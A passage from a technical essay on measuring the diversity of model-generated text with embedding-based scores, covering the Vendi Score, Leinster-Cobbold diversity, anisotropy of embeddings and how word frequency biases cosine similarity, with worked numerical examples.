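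They also answer the objection that a user-supplied matrix makes the result too subjective, replying that "diversity is subjective" because it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. In one of their examples, any two strains of the malaria parasite look nearly identical if researchers compare whole genomes. But a researcher interested in how the immune system recognizes the parasite cares only about a small part of the genome, where the strains may differ a lot. Set X has the same structure, since its answers share nearly all of their text and disagree only in a few words.

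The user also has to choose how to convert distances into similarities. One way is to subtract the distance from 1. Leinster and Cobbold suggest e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u is a constant that the user picks. With the same embedding, setting u = 10 gives set Y a diversity of 2.84 instead of 1.18. In *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) found that the conversion affects how well diversity scores track the temperature at which a model generated its texts. When they replaced cosine similarity with an exponential function of straight-line distance, most of the scores they tested did significantly worse. The exception was PLDiv, their own measure.

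### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, also take a user-supplied similarity matrix and return an effective number, but they get there differently. They divide the n × n matrix K by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent direction in which the answers lie, and for a valid similarity matrix the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

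VS = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

If all the answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If they are all totally dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/n, and the score is n.

For set X, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95 and corresponds to what all four answers share. The second is (1 + 1 − 0.9 − 0.9)/4 = 0.05 and corresponds to the difference between the two sides. The other two are 0. The entropy is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.199, and e^0.199 = 1.22.

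For set Y, the shared part has an eigenvalue of (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.85, and the three remaining directions have (1 − 0.8)/4 = 0.05 each. The entropy is 0.85 × 0.163 + 3 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.588, and e^0.588 = 1.80.

The same similarities give Y an effective number of 1.80 by the Vendi Score and 1.18 by Leinster and Cobbold's formula. They differ because the Vendi Score also depends on how many independent ways the answers vary. Suppose answers differ in tone and stance, and two answers gain 0.5 in similarity for each feature they share. One set has an answer for each combination of tone (formal or casual) and stance (in favor or against). Another has two formal answers in favor and two casual answers against. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, so Rao's entropy is 0.5 for both and Leinster and Cobbold's diversity at q = 2 is 2 for both. The Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first set and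 2 for the second, where tone and stance always go together.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, much as Leinster and Cobbold vary q. At order 0, the score is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is 2 for X and 4 for Y. At infinite order, it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1.05 for X and 1.18 for Y. The effective number of answers in Y therefore ranges from about one to four depending on the order, but it is higher than X's at every order.

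The ranking changes if the evaluator ignores wording and counts only stance, with a distance of 0 between answers that take the same position and 1 between answers that take opposed positions. In X, 8 of the 16 draws now give a distance of 1, so Rao's entropy is 0.5. The similarity matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so the Vendi Score is 2. In Y, every distance is 0, so Rao's entropy is 0 and the Vendi Score is 1.

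| Score | X, embedding | Y, embedding | X, stance | Y, stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rao's entropy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leinster and Cobbold | 1.05 | 1.18 | 2 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 1.22 | 1.80 | 2 | 1 |

All four formulas rank Y as more diverse under the embedding distance and X under the stance distance, so an evaluator couldn't have fixed a bad choice of distance by switching formulas.

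Friedman and Dieng warn that every set looks diverse if the similarity function is too sensitive, and none does if it isn't sensitive enough. When they measured the diversity of image captions by the overlap of word sequences, five human captions of the same picture scored 4.88 out of a possible 5, which means they counted as almost completely dissimilar. A similarity function based on meaning would presumably have given a much lower score.

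### When the formulas disagree

Formulas that agree on X and Y can rank other sets differently. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, which is Rao's entropy with equal weights, but the least diverse by the Vendi Score. Its molecules had little in common on average, but they included clusters of exact or near duplicates.

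Duplicates in a large set barely change an average over pairs. A hundred totally dissimilar answers have a Rao's entropy of 0.99. If a model instead gives 50 totally dissimilar answers twice each, the entropy is 0.98, while the Vendi Score falls from 100 to 50. The drop from 100 to 50 is much more informative for someone checking whether a model repeats itself. Leinster and Cobbold's formula also gives 100 and 50, so the problem here is the scale of Rao's entropy, which can be fixed by converting the entropy to an effective number.

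In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) choose among formulas by stating rules that a diversity score should obey. One rule, monotonicity, is that diversity should rise if some distances grow and none shrink. Another, uniqueness, is that replacing a duplicate with something new should also raise diversity.

Mean pairwise distance obeys monotonicity but can break uniqueness. If two answers are at 0 on a scale and two are at 1, the mean distance is 0.67. Moving one answer from 0 to 0.5 creates three distinct positions instead of two but lowers the mean to 0.58. This matters for opinion data because mean pairwise distance can score a set with two extreme camps above one that also has someone in the middle. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of points on a line where both mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score fall when they should rise.

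The Vendi Score can also violate monotonicity. Suppose there are three answers, and the middle one has a cosine of 0.7 with each of the others. If the outer two have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, the score is 2.07. If they move apart until their cosine is 0, the score drops to 1.93, because the middle answer is now almost an exact blend of the other two and adds hardly any new direction. Whether that is a defect depends on whether a blend of two existing answers should count as a third answer. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* doesn't use such cases to argue that any one measure is best for a particular application, which seems right.

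### Variety, balance and disparity

Part of the disagreement arises because "diversity" covers several properties. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) separates three. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Increasing any one of these increases diversity if the other two stay the same.

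Stirling points out that variety and balance already depend on disparity, because someone has to decide which differences are big enough to make a new category. He considers an electricity system that uses coal, nuclear and renewables more diverse than one that draws equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas, even though the first has three sources and the second has four. But "renewables" could be split into wind, solar, hydro and several others. In the same way, set Y has a variety of 1 if the categories are positions and 4 if they are wordings.

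Disparity isn't enough by itself either. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three more similar ones. Stirling proposes a formula in which the user can vary how much each property matters:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β, summed over all pairs of different categories

When α and β are both 1, the result is half of Rao's entropy because the formula counts each pair once. When both are 0, the formula counts pairs of categories, which measures variety. It measures balance when only α is 0, and disparity when only β is 0. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three in a uniquely correct way, and recommends trying several settings to see how much the result changes.

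### Testing the measures on known differences

Su and colleagues used Stirling's three components to test 21 embedding-based measures, which they sorted into four families. Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, summarize the pairwise distances directly. Geometry-based measures use the shape of the cloud of embeddings, such as its volume. Distribution-based measures, including the Vendi Score, measure how the embeddings are spread, often using entropy. Graph-based measures treat the texts as points in a network, with distances as the links.

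The benchmark EmbDivBench consists of series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items. Only one component of diversity changes within a series. For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50. For balance, the 50 categories range from equally common to a split where one holds half of the items and the next four together hold 30%. For disparity, the 50 categories belong to between 10 and 50 broader groups, which assumes that categories from different groups are further apart.

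Su and colleagues built every series in two versions. The simulated version uses random vectors arranged in clusters and no embedding model. The other uses sentences from English Wikipedia, where the categories are topics such as anthropology and the broader groups are domains such as the humanities. They turned these sentences into vectors with a small embedding model called MiniLM. They then checked whether each measure ordered the five datasets correctly, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

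No measure responded to only one component, which would have required a correlation of at least 0.9 with that component and between -0.2 and 0.2 with each of the other two. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a rise in any of these scores whether a model has produced more kinds of answer, spread its answers more evenly, or moved them further apart.

The measures also did much worse on real text than on simulated vectors. Six reached at least 0.9 on all three components in the simulated tier, with little variation between seeds, but none did on Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance did well on the simulated data, but its average correlation fell by about half on Wikipedia. The Vendi Score and Graph Entropy beat mean pairwise distance on every component in both tiers. Graph Entropy had the best average on Wikipedia, at 0.88, followed by the best geometry-based measure at 0.85 and the best distance-based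 one at 0.82. The Vendi Score reached 0.77. Disparity, the component that most directly concerns how different the answers are, was the hardest to detect in both tiers.

For each text, Graph Entropy divides the distances to all the others by their total, so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result. It then adds up these entropies. Because of the division, multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the score. Set Y gets 4 × ln 3 = 4.39, and four equally distant answers on four unrelated subjects would get the same. EmbDivBench wouldn't reveal this, because its datasets change how the items cluster and don't stretch all the distances at once. Graph Entropy also grows with the number of texts, so it can't compare sets of different sizes. It may be the best of the 21 at ordering large collections by topic, but it would be a poor way to tell whether four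 answers really differ.

### The same test with other embeddings

Su and colleagues re-encoded the Wikipedia sentences with two larger embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, and found broadly the same pattern. No measure was perfect, disparity was still the hardest component, and the four families of measures ranked in the same order, with graph-based measures first and distance-based ones last.

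The finding on mean pairwise distance was less consistent across embedding models. With MiniLM, it detected neither variety nor balance well. With Qwen3, it did reasonably well on both, and with E5 it tracked balance closely but did poorly on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity also depended on the model, falling from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. For disparity, the researchers therefore recommend another graph-based measure, the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. Its correlation with disparity averaged 0.70 across the three models, compared with 0.61 for Graph Entropy.

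Su and colleagues still advise flatly against mean pairwise distance. They base their main conclusions on MiniLM because it was trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, whereas the two larger models were optimized for search. That is a fair reason, but many evaluators use embeddings built for search, and for them the case against mean pairwise distance is weaker than Su and colleagues suggest. A fourth embedding model, trained to capture writing style, missed the differences in topic, as the researchers expected, and no formula can recover differences that the embedding leaves out.

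The benchmark has other limits, most of which its creators acknowledge. It uses topic as a stand-in for meaning, and when one of them checked 750 sentences, 17.9% didn't support their assigned topic. The error rate was similar across the five levels, so it probably didn't change the ordering. Some topics from different domains are close in meaning, such as "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician". All the text is single sentences in one language, and 10,000 of them is far more than the ten or so answers an evaluator might collect per prompt. More importantly for opinion research, a sentence for a policy and a sentence against it would usually belong to the same topic, so a measure could get a perfect score on EmbDivBench and still rank Y above X.

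In other studies, the choice of embedding model made less difference. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored creative texts from language models with three embedding models. Two gave nearly interchangeable scores, with correlations of at least 0.94, and the third deviated slightly more, mainly on diversity. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) used an effective-number score to measure how much the outputs of a group of AI agents differ. It compared two embedding models across seven datasets with 2 to 16 agents. The raw scores weren't comparable, but the two models ranked the experimental settings similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Diversity correlated with accuracy under both models, but more strongly under one (0.40) than the other (0.23).

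These results are reassuring for anyone who only needs to know which of several settings produces more varied text. But they test whether embedding models agree, and models that agree can all miss the same differences. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models on solutions to maths problems. With all four, cosine distance did not reliably distinguish differences in approach from differences in phrasing.

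## What do cosine scores mean when all the vectors point in similar directions?

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compares two popular embedding models on the same collection of texts. Randomly chosen pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of about 0.02 in all-MiniLM-L6 and about 0.70 in E5-large, whose vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. A score of 0.70 is therefore strong evidence that two sentences are similar in MiniLM, but no evidence of similarity in E5-large.

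### Adding a shared vector

Take two texts with nothing in common, whose embeddings u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Now add the same vector m to both, where m has length c and is perpendicular to u and v. The product of the new vectors is

(u + m)·(v + m) = u·v + u·m + m·v + m·m = 0 + 0 + 0 + c²

By Pythagoras, each new vector has length √(1 + c²), so

cosine = c² / (c² + 1)

With c = 2, the cosine rises from 0 to 4/5 = 0.8, even though the texts still have nothing in common.

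If the original cosine was s instead of 0, the same steps give a new cosine of (s + c²)/(1 + c²). The semantic distance goes from 1 − s to (1 − s)/(1 + c²). With c = 2, every distance shrinks to a fifth of what it was.

This shift makes any fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose an evaluator counts two answers as "the same" if their cosine is above 0.8, a cutoff that some research on homogeneity uses. After the shift, every pair with an original cosine above 0 would count as the same. Comparisons across embedding models fail too, because the shift reduces a set's mean pairwise distance from 0.5 to 0.1.

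Dividing every distance by five doesn't change the order of the pairs or how mean pairwise distance and Rao's entropy rank sets of answers.

Adding the same vector to every embedding can change which of two sets has the higher Vendi Score. Suppose one set of four answers consists of two pairs of duplicates, with a cosine of 0 between the pairs, and another consists of four different answers, with a cosine of 0.7 between any two. Their Vendi Scores are 2.00 and 2.18, so the set without duplicates looks more diverse. Adding a shared vector of length 2 changes the scores to 1.38 and 1.26, so the set with duplicates now scores higher.

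The order of pairs does change if some texts have more of the shared vector than others. For two texts whose shared parts have lengths a and b, the cosine is

(s + ab) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

Two unrelated texts score 0.80 if both have a shared part of length 2. Two related texts with an original cosine of 0.5 score only 0.79 if one has a shared part of length 2 and the other of length 1, so the unrelated pair looks closer. Word frequency is one suspected cause of such differences in the length of the shared part. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) linked it to distorted cosine scores.

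Uneven crowding can also produce hubs, texts that are near neighbours of very many others. If the texts in a collection are unrelated and each has a shared part of length 2, every pair has a cosine of 0.80. Another unrelated text with a shared part of length 4 would have a cosine of 0.87 with each of them, making it the nearest neighbour of every text in the collection. An evaluator who matches each of a model's answers to the nearest human answer could therefore match many different opinions to one hub.

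### Dominant dimensions in early language models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured crowding in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. Ethayarajh ran the models on sentences from public semantic similarity datasets and, for each layer (one stage of a model's processing), averaged the cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

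Raw scores from such a layer are easy to misread. If random words average a cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word that score 0.95 are further apart than the average unrelated pair, even though 0.95 would normally mean the model represents them almost identically. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each score. In the worked example, this would bring the unrelated pair back from 0.8 to 0, but a pair with an original cosine of 0.5 would end up at 0.1, because subtraction doesn't undo the shrinkage in the gaps between scores.

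Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, investigated why the vectors point in similar directions. Cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each of a model's 768 dimensions contributed to the average cosine between random words from Wikipedia. In one layer of the XLNet model, a single dimension contributed 99.6% of that average.

A dimension that is large but nearly constant acts like the shared vector, raising every score without changing the order much. A dimension that varies a lot between texts can change the order even if its average is zero. To separate the two effects, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimensions and checked how well the new scores predicted the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the top dimension contributed 76% of the average cosine, but the scores computed without it still explained 82% of the variation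 in the original scores. Without the top three, they explained only 23%. In BERT's second-to-last layer, deleting just one dimension lowered this figure to 5%.

The dimensions that dominated the cosine correlated strongly with a word's position and with punctuation, and they were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Cosine scores on these layers would mostly have measured things other than meaning.

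### What carries over to current embedding models

These results are about individual words inside models not trained to compare texts. Contrastive training spreads out the vectors of sentence-embedding models, according to work reviewed in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025).

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* tested how much crowding still matters, using 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. It classed a model as crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on the nine crowded models, but by only 0.001 on the ten well-spread ones. The improvement on the crowded models came from measures that limit the influence of any single large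 dimension.

The average cosine between random texts is a poor guide to which group a model belongs to. E5-large has an average of 0.70, but its largest dimension accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, so its scores are inflated but their order is usable, as in the worked example. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model without embedding training, has a lower average of 0.57, but one dimension accounts for 15% of the variance, and cosine orders its pairs noticeably worse than the alternatives do.

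Most of the models whose vectors pointed in similar directions were plain language models, so the older warnings apply mainly to people who take vectors directly from a chatbot's internals. The exception was E5-Mistral, which had contrastive training. Su and colleagues used a model from the same line to check their results on diversity measures. This may be one reason those results varied with the embedding model.

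The uniform kind of crowding is still common. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 38 models. The average vector would be close to zero if the embeddings pointed equally in all directions, but its length was 0.19 in MiniLM and up to 0.86 in other models. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between random pairs in a large collection is almost exactly the square of this length, so these lengths correspond to average cosines of about 0.04 and 0.74. The worked example with c = 2, where the length is 0.89, is only slightly more extreme than some real models.

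Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with long average vectors, so their sample can't show how common such models are. It does show that the average vector depends mostly on the model rather than the texts. In a multilingual version of E5, the average over English sentences had a cosine of 0.97 with the average over ten languages. Adding an instruction to classify the text changed the average more, giving a cosine of 0.87 with the original, so an evaluator who changes the instruction between two sets of answers may also change the baseline.

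### The same sentences, from 0.231 to 0.865

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, show what this does to a diversity score. They computed the mean pairwise distance between sentences in five collections, using five embedding models. Three of the collections were abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the novel *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and Wikipedia articles:

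| Embedding model | arXiv abstracts | *Alice* | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| gte-large | 0.249 | 0.202 | 0.261 |
| bge-large | 0.505 | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.789 | 0.697 | 0.900 |
| all-mpnet | 0.865 | 0.747 | 0.897 |

Scores for the arXiv abstracts differ by up to 0.63 between embedding models. For any one model, scores differ by at most about 0.20 between collections, and for gte-large by only 0.06. A reader who compared a published score of 0.29 for Wikipedia with one of 0.75 for *Alice* from a different model would conclude that a children's book is far more varied than an encyclopedia, even though all five models score Wikipedia as more varied.

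But the models don't always rank the collections in the same order. The abstracts score as more varied than *Alice* with all-mpnet but less varied with bge-large. A uniform shift can't cause this reversal, so the two models must also differ in which sentences they place close together. Correcting for the baseline would make their scores easier to compare but wouldn't settle which collection is more diverse.

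Gao and colleagues argue that crowding is a consequence of pooling, the step that combines many word vectors into one, and not a defect of the model. Averaging vectors that point in different directions pulls the result towards the middle. If a text has k sentences with embeddings of length 1 and a mean pairwise distance of C, the average distance between those sentences and their pooled vector is

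1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

When a text's embedding is the average of its unit-length sentence embeddings, it resembles the individual sentences less as they become more varied. For ten sentences with a mean pairwise cosine distance of 0.2, the mean distance from a sentence to the text's embedding is 0.09. When the mean pairwise distance is 0.6, it rises to 0.32.

They tested this by lengthening texts in two ways. Repeating each arXiv sentence ten times lowered the mean pairwise distance a little, and joining each sentence to nine random ones lowered it about three times as much. Joining random sentences also made search results worse, while repetition almost always left the nearest neighbour unchanged. This could affect evaluations of chatbots, because answers that each cover ten considerations may look more alike than answers that each make one point, even if the longer answers contain more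 ideas.

But pooling varied sentences can't explain the differences in the table, because all five models embedded the same single sentences. Gao and colleagues list training objectives, data and the number of dimensions among the possible reasons.

Researchers also disagree about whether crowding is inherent to transformers, the design behind nearly all of these models. Ethayarajh suspected that it was inherent to, or at least a by-product of, representing words in context. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), as cited by Ren and colleagues, hold that it is inherent to self-attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different words. Timkey and van Schijndel instead call it an artifact of cosine's sensitivity to a few unusual dimensions. For evaluators, the cause matters less than the fact that training can remove most of the crowding, even if the design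 tends to produce it. MiniLM is a transformer, and its random pairs average 0.02.

### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raised the more basic objection that the cosine has no definite value in some models. They studied simple recommender systems, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item. These systems predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products.

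Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the films have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first entry of every film by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine is now 0.8. Rescaling the second entry instead would make it −0.8. Since the predictions are the same in all three cases, they give no reason to prefer any of these cosines.

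Regularization, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small, determines whether training produces a single set of cosines. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item vectors, rescaling doesn't affect it, and the cosines stay arbitrary. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a valid solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, only one set of cosines is possible, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of meaning.

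They proved this only for linear models but expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the ambiguity disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1, because rescaling would change the lengths. The proof has a gap, since stretching one dimension while shrinking another can leave the lengths unchanged. Scaled to length 1, the two films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a cosine of 0. Stretching the first dimension and shrinking the second can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5. This works only because the two films have the same squared entries. That is very unlikely to happen across thousands of varied texts, so Bouhsine's conclusion holds in practice.

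Under this argument, the warning doesn't apply to most sentence-embedding models. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes vectors of length 1 as widely used in contrastive training. Bouhsine concedes that the warning still applies to models trained without this constraint, and that scaling their vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because training has already stretched them arbitrarily.

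Cosine scores can be a bad measure of meaning even when training determines them, and contrastive training doesn't fully determine their level. Adding the same vector of length 2 to every unit-length embedding, at right angles to them all, shrinks the gaps between cosine scores to a fifth. Dividing the temperature in the contrastive loss by five cancels the effect on the loss exactly. Two models could therefore have the same loss and rank pairs in the same order, even though one scores unrelated texts at 0 and the other at 0.8.

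### What each correction treats as noise

The simplest correction is to subtract the average vector from every embedding and scale the results back to length 1. This assumes that what all texts share is noise, which is reasonable if the average comes from a large outside collection, such as the Wikipedia sentences that Ren and colleagues used.

Subtracting the average of the answers under study is a serious mistake, because it removes the agreement that the evaluator wants to measure. In the earlier diversity example, the mean pairwise distance was 0.067 for set X, which was split between two positions, and 0.2 for set Y, which had only one. If an evaluator subtracts each set's own average, both sets get a mean pairwise distance of 1.33.

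Projection removes each embedding's entire component along the average direction, however large it is, so it also discards differences in the size of that component as if they were noise. In the uneven example, where two related texts scored 0.79 and two unrelated ones 0.80, projection would restore the original cosines of 0.5 and 0.

Another method subtracts the average and then deletes the top principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. This assumes that the largest differences between texts are the least meaningful. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* found that deleting ten such directions raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.32 to 0.42 on crowded models, but lowered it by 0.014 on well-spread ones, where the top directions carried real information. The risk of losing such information is greater with answers to a single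 political question, because they could vary most in the direction that separates support from opposition.

Whitening, the most drastic correction, rescales the principal components so that the embeddings vary equally along all of them. This assumes that a direction with a lot of variation is no more meaningful than one with hardly any. Ren and colleagues compared these corrections on five models, using hundreds of tasks for each. Whitening lowered the task scores of all five models, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Projection changed the scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. Even for a model whose average vector had a length of 0.85, projection raised the score by only 0.62 points, as one would expect if most of the crowding is a uniform shift that barely affects how pairs are ranked.

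*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* cites a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif, who found that spreading the vectors out more evenly doesn't necessarily help with clustering, the task of sorting texts into groups. This is plausible because vectors that fall into a few tight groups can't also be spread evenly in every direction. If a population's answers to a question fall into three camps, a correction that spreads the vectors out could blur the boundaries between them.

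## Does the frequency of words in training data change the distances?

The frequency of words in training data does change the distances between individual words. BERT tends to give two uses of a common word a lower cosine similarity than two uses of a rare one, even when people judge the meanings to be equally close. Some older embeddings instead make common words look too similar. There is much less evidence about sentences and whole answers, which are what evaluators usually compare.

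### Common words in BERT

Zhou and colleagues used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same thing in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball", but "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". For each pair, they computed the cosine between BERT's vectors for the two uses of the word. They estimated how often each word appeared in BERT's training data by counting it in Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

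They then ran separate regressions for the same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so the labelled difference in meaning couldn't explain the result. For the same-meaning pairs, the fitted line was roughly

cosine = constant − 0.010 × log₂(frequency) + controls

Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.010, after controlling for the word's number of dictionary senses, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. At that rate, the cosine is about 0.10 lower for a word that is 1,000 times as common (about ten doublings). For different-meaning pairs, the cosine fell by 0.013 per doubling.

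Zhou and colleagues compared BERT with the experts by counting a pair as "same meaning" if its cosine was above 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training data. Among the tenth of pairs with the most common words, the experts had labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but 25% had a cosine above the cutoff.

In a second dataset, people rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10. Common words again had lower cosines after controlling for the rating and the number of senses. The cosine fell by 0.016 per doubling of word frequency when both sentences used the same word, and by 0.008 when they used different words. But adding frequency to a regression that predicted the ratings and already included the cosine raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. So frequency accounts for only a small part of the overall disagreement between cosine and human judgment,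 even though the gap for the most common words is large.

### Why a wider spread lowers the cosine

Zhou and colleagues took BERT's vectors for ten uses of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball that contains all ten. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Common words also tend to have more senses, but frequency still helped predict the radius after controlling for the number of senses.

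They explain how a larger ball could lower the cosine with an argument in two dimensions. Suppose the uses of a word fill a disc of radius r whose centre is at distance R from the origin. Cosine depends only on direction, so project every point onto a circle around the origin. The disc becomes an arc with an angle of

2 × arcsin(r/R)

Suppose a second word's vector points along one edge of the arc, and people consider two uses similar if their vectors are within 10° of each other. With R = 10 and r = 2, the arc covers 23°, so 43% of the uses along it are similar to the second word. With r = 4, the arc covers 47°, and only 21% are similar. This assumes that the uses are spread evenly along the arc and that the second word stays at its edge as the disc grows.

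Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why a common word has a low cosine with itself in another sentence. The earlier example, in which perpendicular vectors all gained a shared part of length c, can explain it. Let the shared part stand for what all uses of a word have in common, and let the part that depends on the sentence have length d instead of 1. The cosine between two uses is then

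c² / (c² + d²)

With c = 2, the cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.64 if the uses spread out so that d grows from 1 to 1.5.

### A correction based on frequency

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, propose a different explanation. They averaged each word's BERT vectors over many sentences and found that common words had longer average vectors. The correlation with log frequency was 0.38 for most words but only 0.17 for stop words such as "the". Since the cosine formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, they suspected that the longer vectors were pulling the cosine down. They corrected for this by also dividing the cosine by a factor for each word,

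α = 1 + m(b − log frequency)

which gets smaller as the word gets more common. They chose m and b, separately for stop words and other words, to maximize accuracy on the training portion of the dataset with same-meaning and different-meaning labels.

On that training data, the correction cut the slope of cosine against frequency by 52% for same-meaning pairs and 57% for different-meaning pairs. On pairs held back from training, it raised the share of same-meaning pairs correctly identified from 75% to 84%, but lowered the share of "same meaning" labels that were correct from 64% to 61%. If those pairs were split evenly between the two labels, overall accuracy fell from about 66% to 65%. Lowering the cosine cutoff would also have identified more same-meaning pairs while mislabelling more different-meaning ones. The title's claim to have solved the problem is therefore too strong, especially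 as Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tested only one model on one English dataset.

The explanation based on vector length is also doubtful, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. The correction adjusts for frequency directly, so it doesn't depend on what causes the bias.

### Older embeddings have the opposite bias

Word2vec, GloVe and FastText are static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work that ranked words from most to least common and looked at each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours. The neighbours' average rank was about 1,000 × (the word's own rank)^0.17, or roughly 2,200 for the 100th most common word and 4,800 for the 10,000th. Faruqui and colleagues concluded that words of similar frequency end up closer together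 than their meanings justify.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained all three systems on English Wikipedia. They then averaged the cosine over random pairs of words at each combination of frequencies. Pairs of common words had the highest average in all three systems. To test whether this was because common words really are closer in meaning, the researchers shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and trained the systems again. Each word kept its frequency but lost any meaningful context. If frequency had no effect, the average cosine should now have been the same for every combination.

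The averages still depended on frequency, and pairs of common words still scored high, in all 78 combinations of training settings that Valentini and colleagues tried. The same was true when they used Euclidean distance instead of cosine.

Valentini and colleagues then tested the effect on a common measure of gender bias, which subtracts a word's cosine similarity with "he" from its cosine similarity with "she". A positive score means the word is more associated with women. "He" appears about 12 million times in their Wikipedia text. They deleted random sentences containing it until 10,000 uses were left, which should hardly change the kinds of context it appears in. With GloVe, this could make "war" and "battle" score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Scores that compared "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor" also shifted. They suggest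 choosing comparison words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies match.

The formula with c and d suggests why the bias runs in opposite directions. In shuffled text, a static embedding can learn almost nothing about a common word except that it is common, so common words have a large shared part. In BERT, a word's vector differs from sentence to sentence, and common words have a larger sentence-dependent part. Frequency would then raise c in the static embeddings and d in BERT. But the two experiments also measured different things. Valentini and colleagues averaged over random pairs of different words, while Zhou and colleagues compared cosines with human judgments, often for two uses of the same word.

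### How this could affect a score for a group

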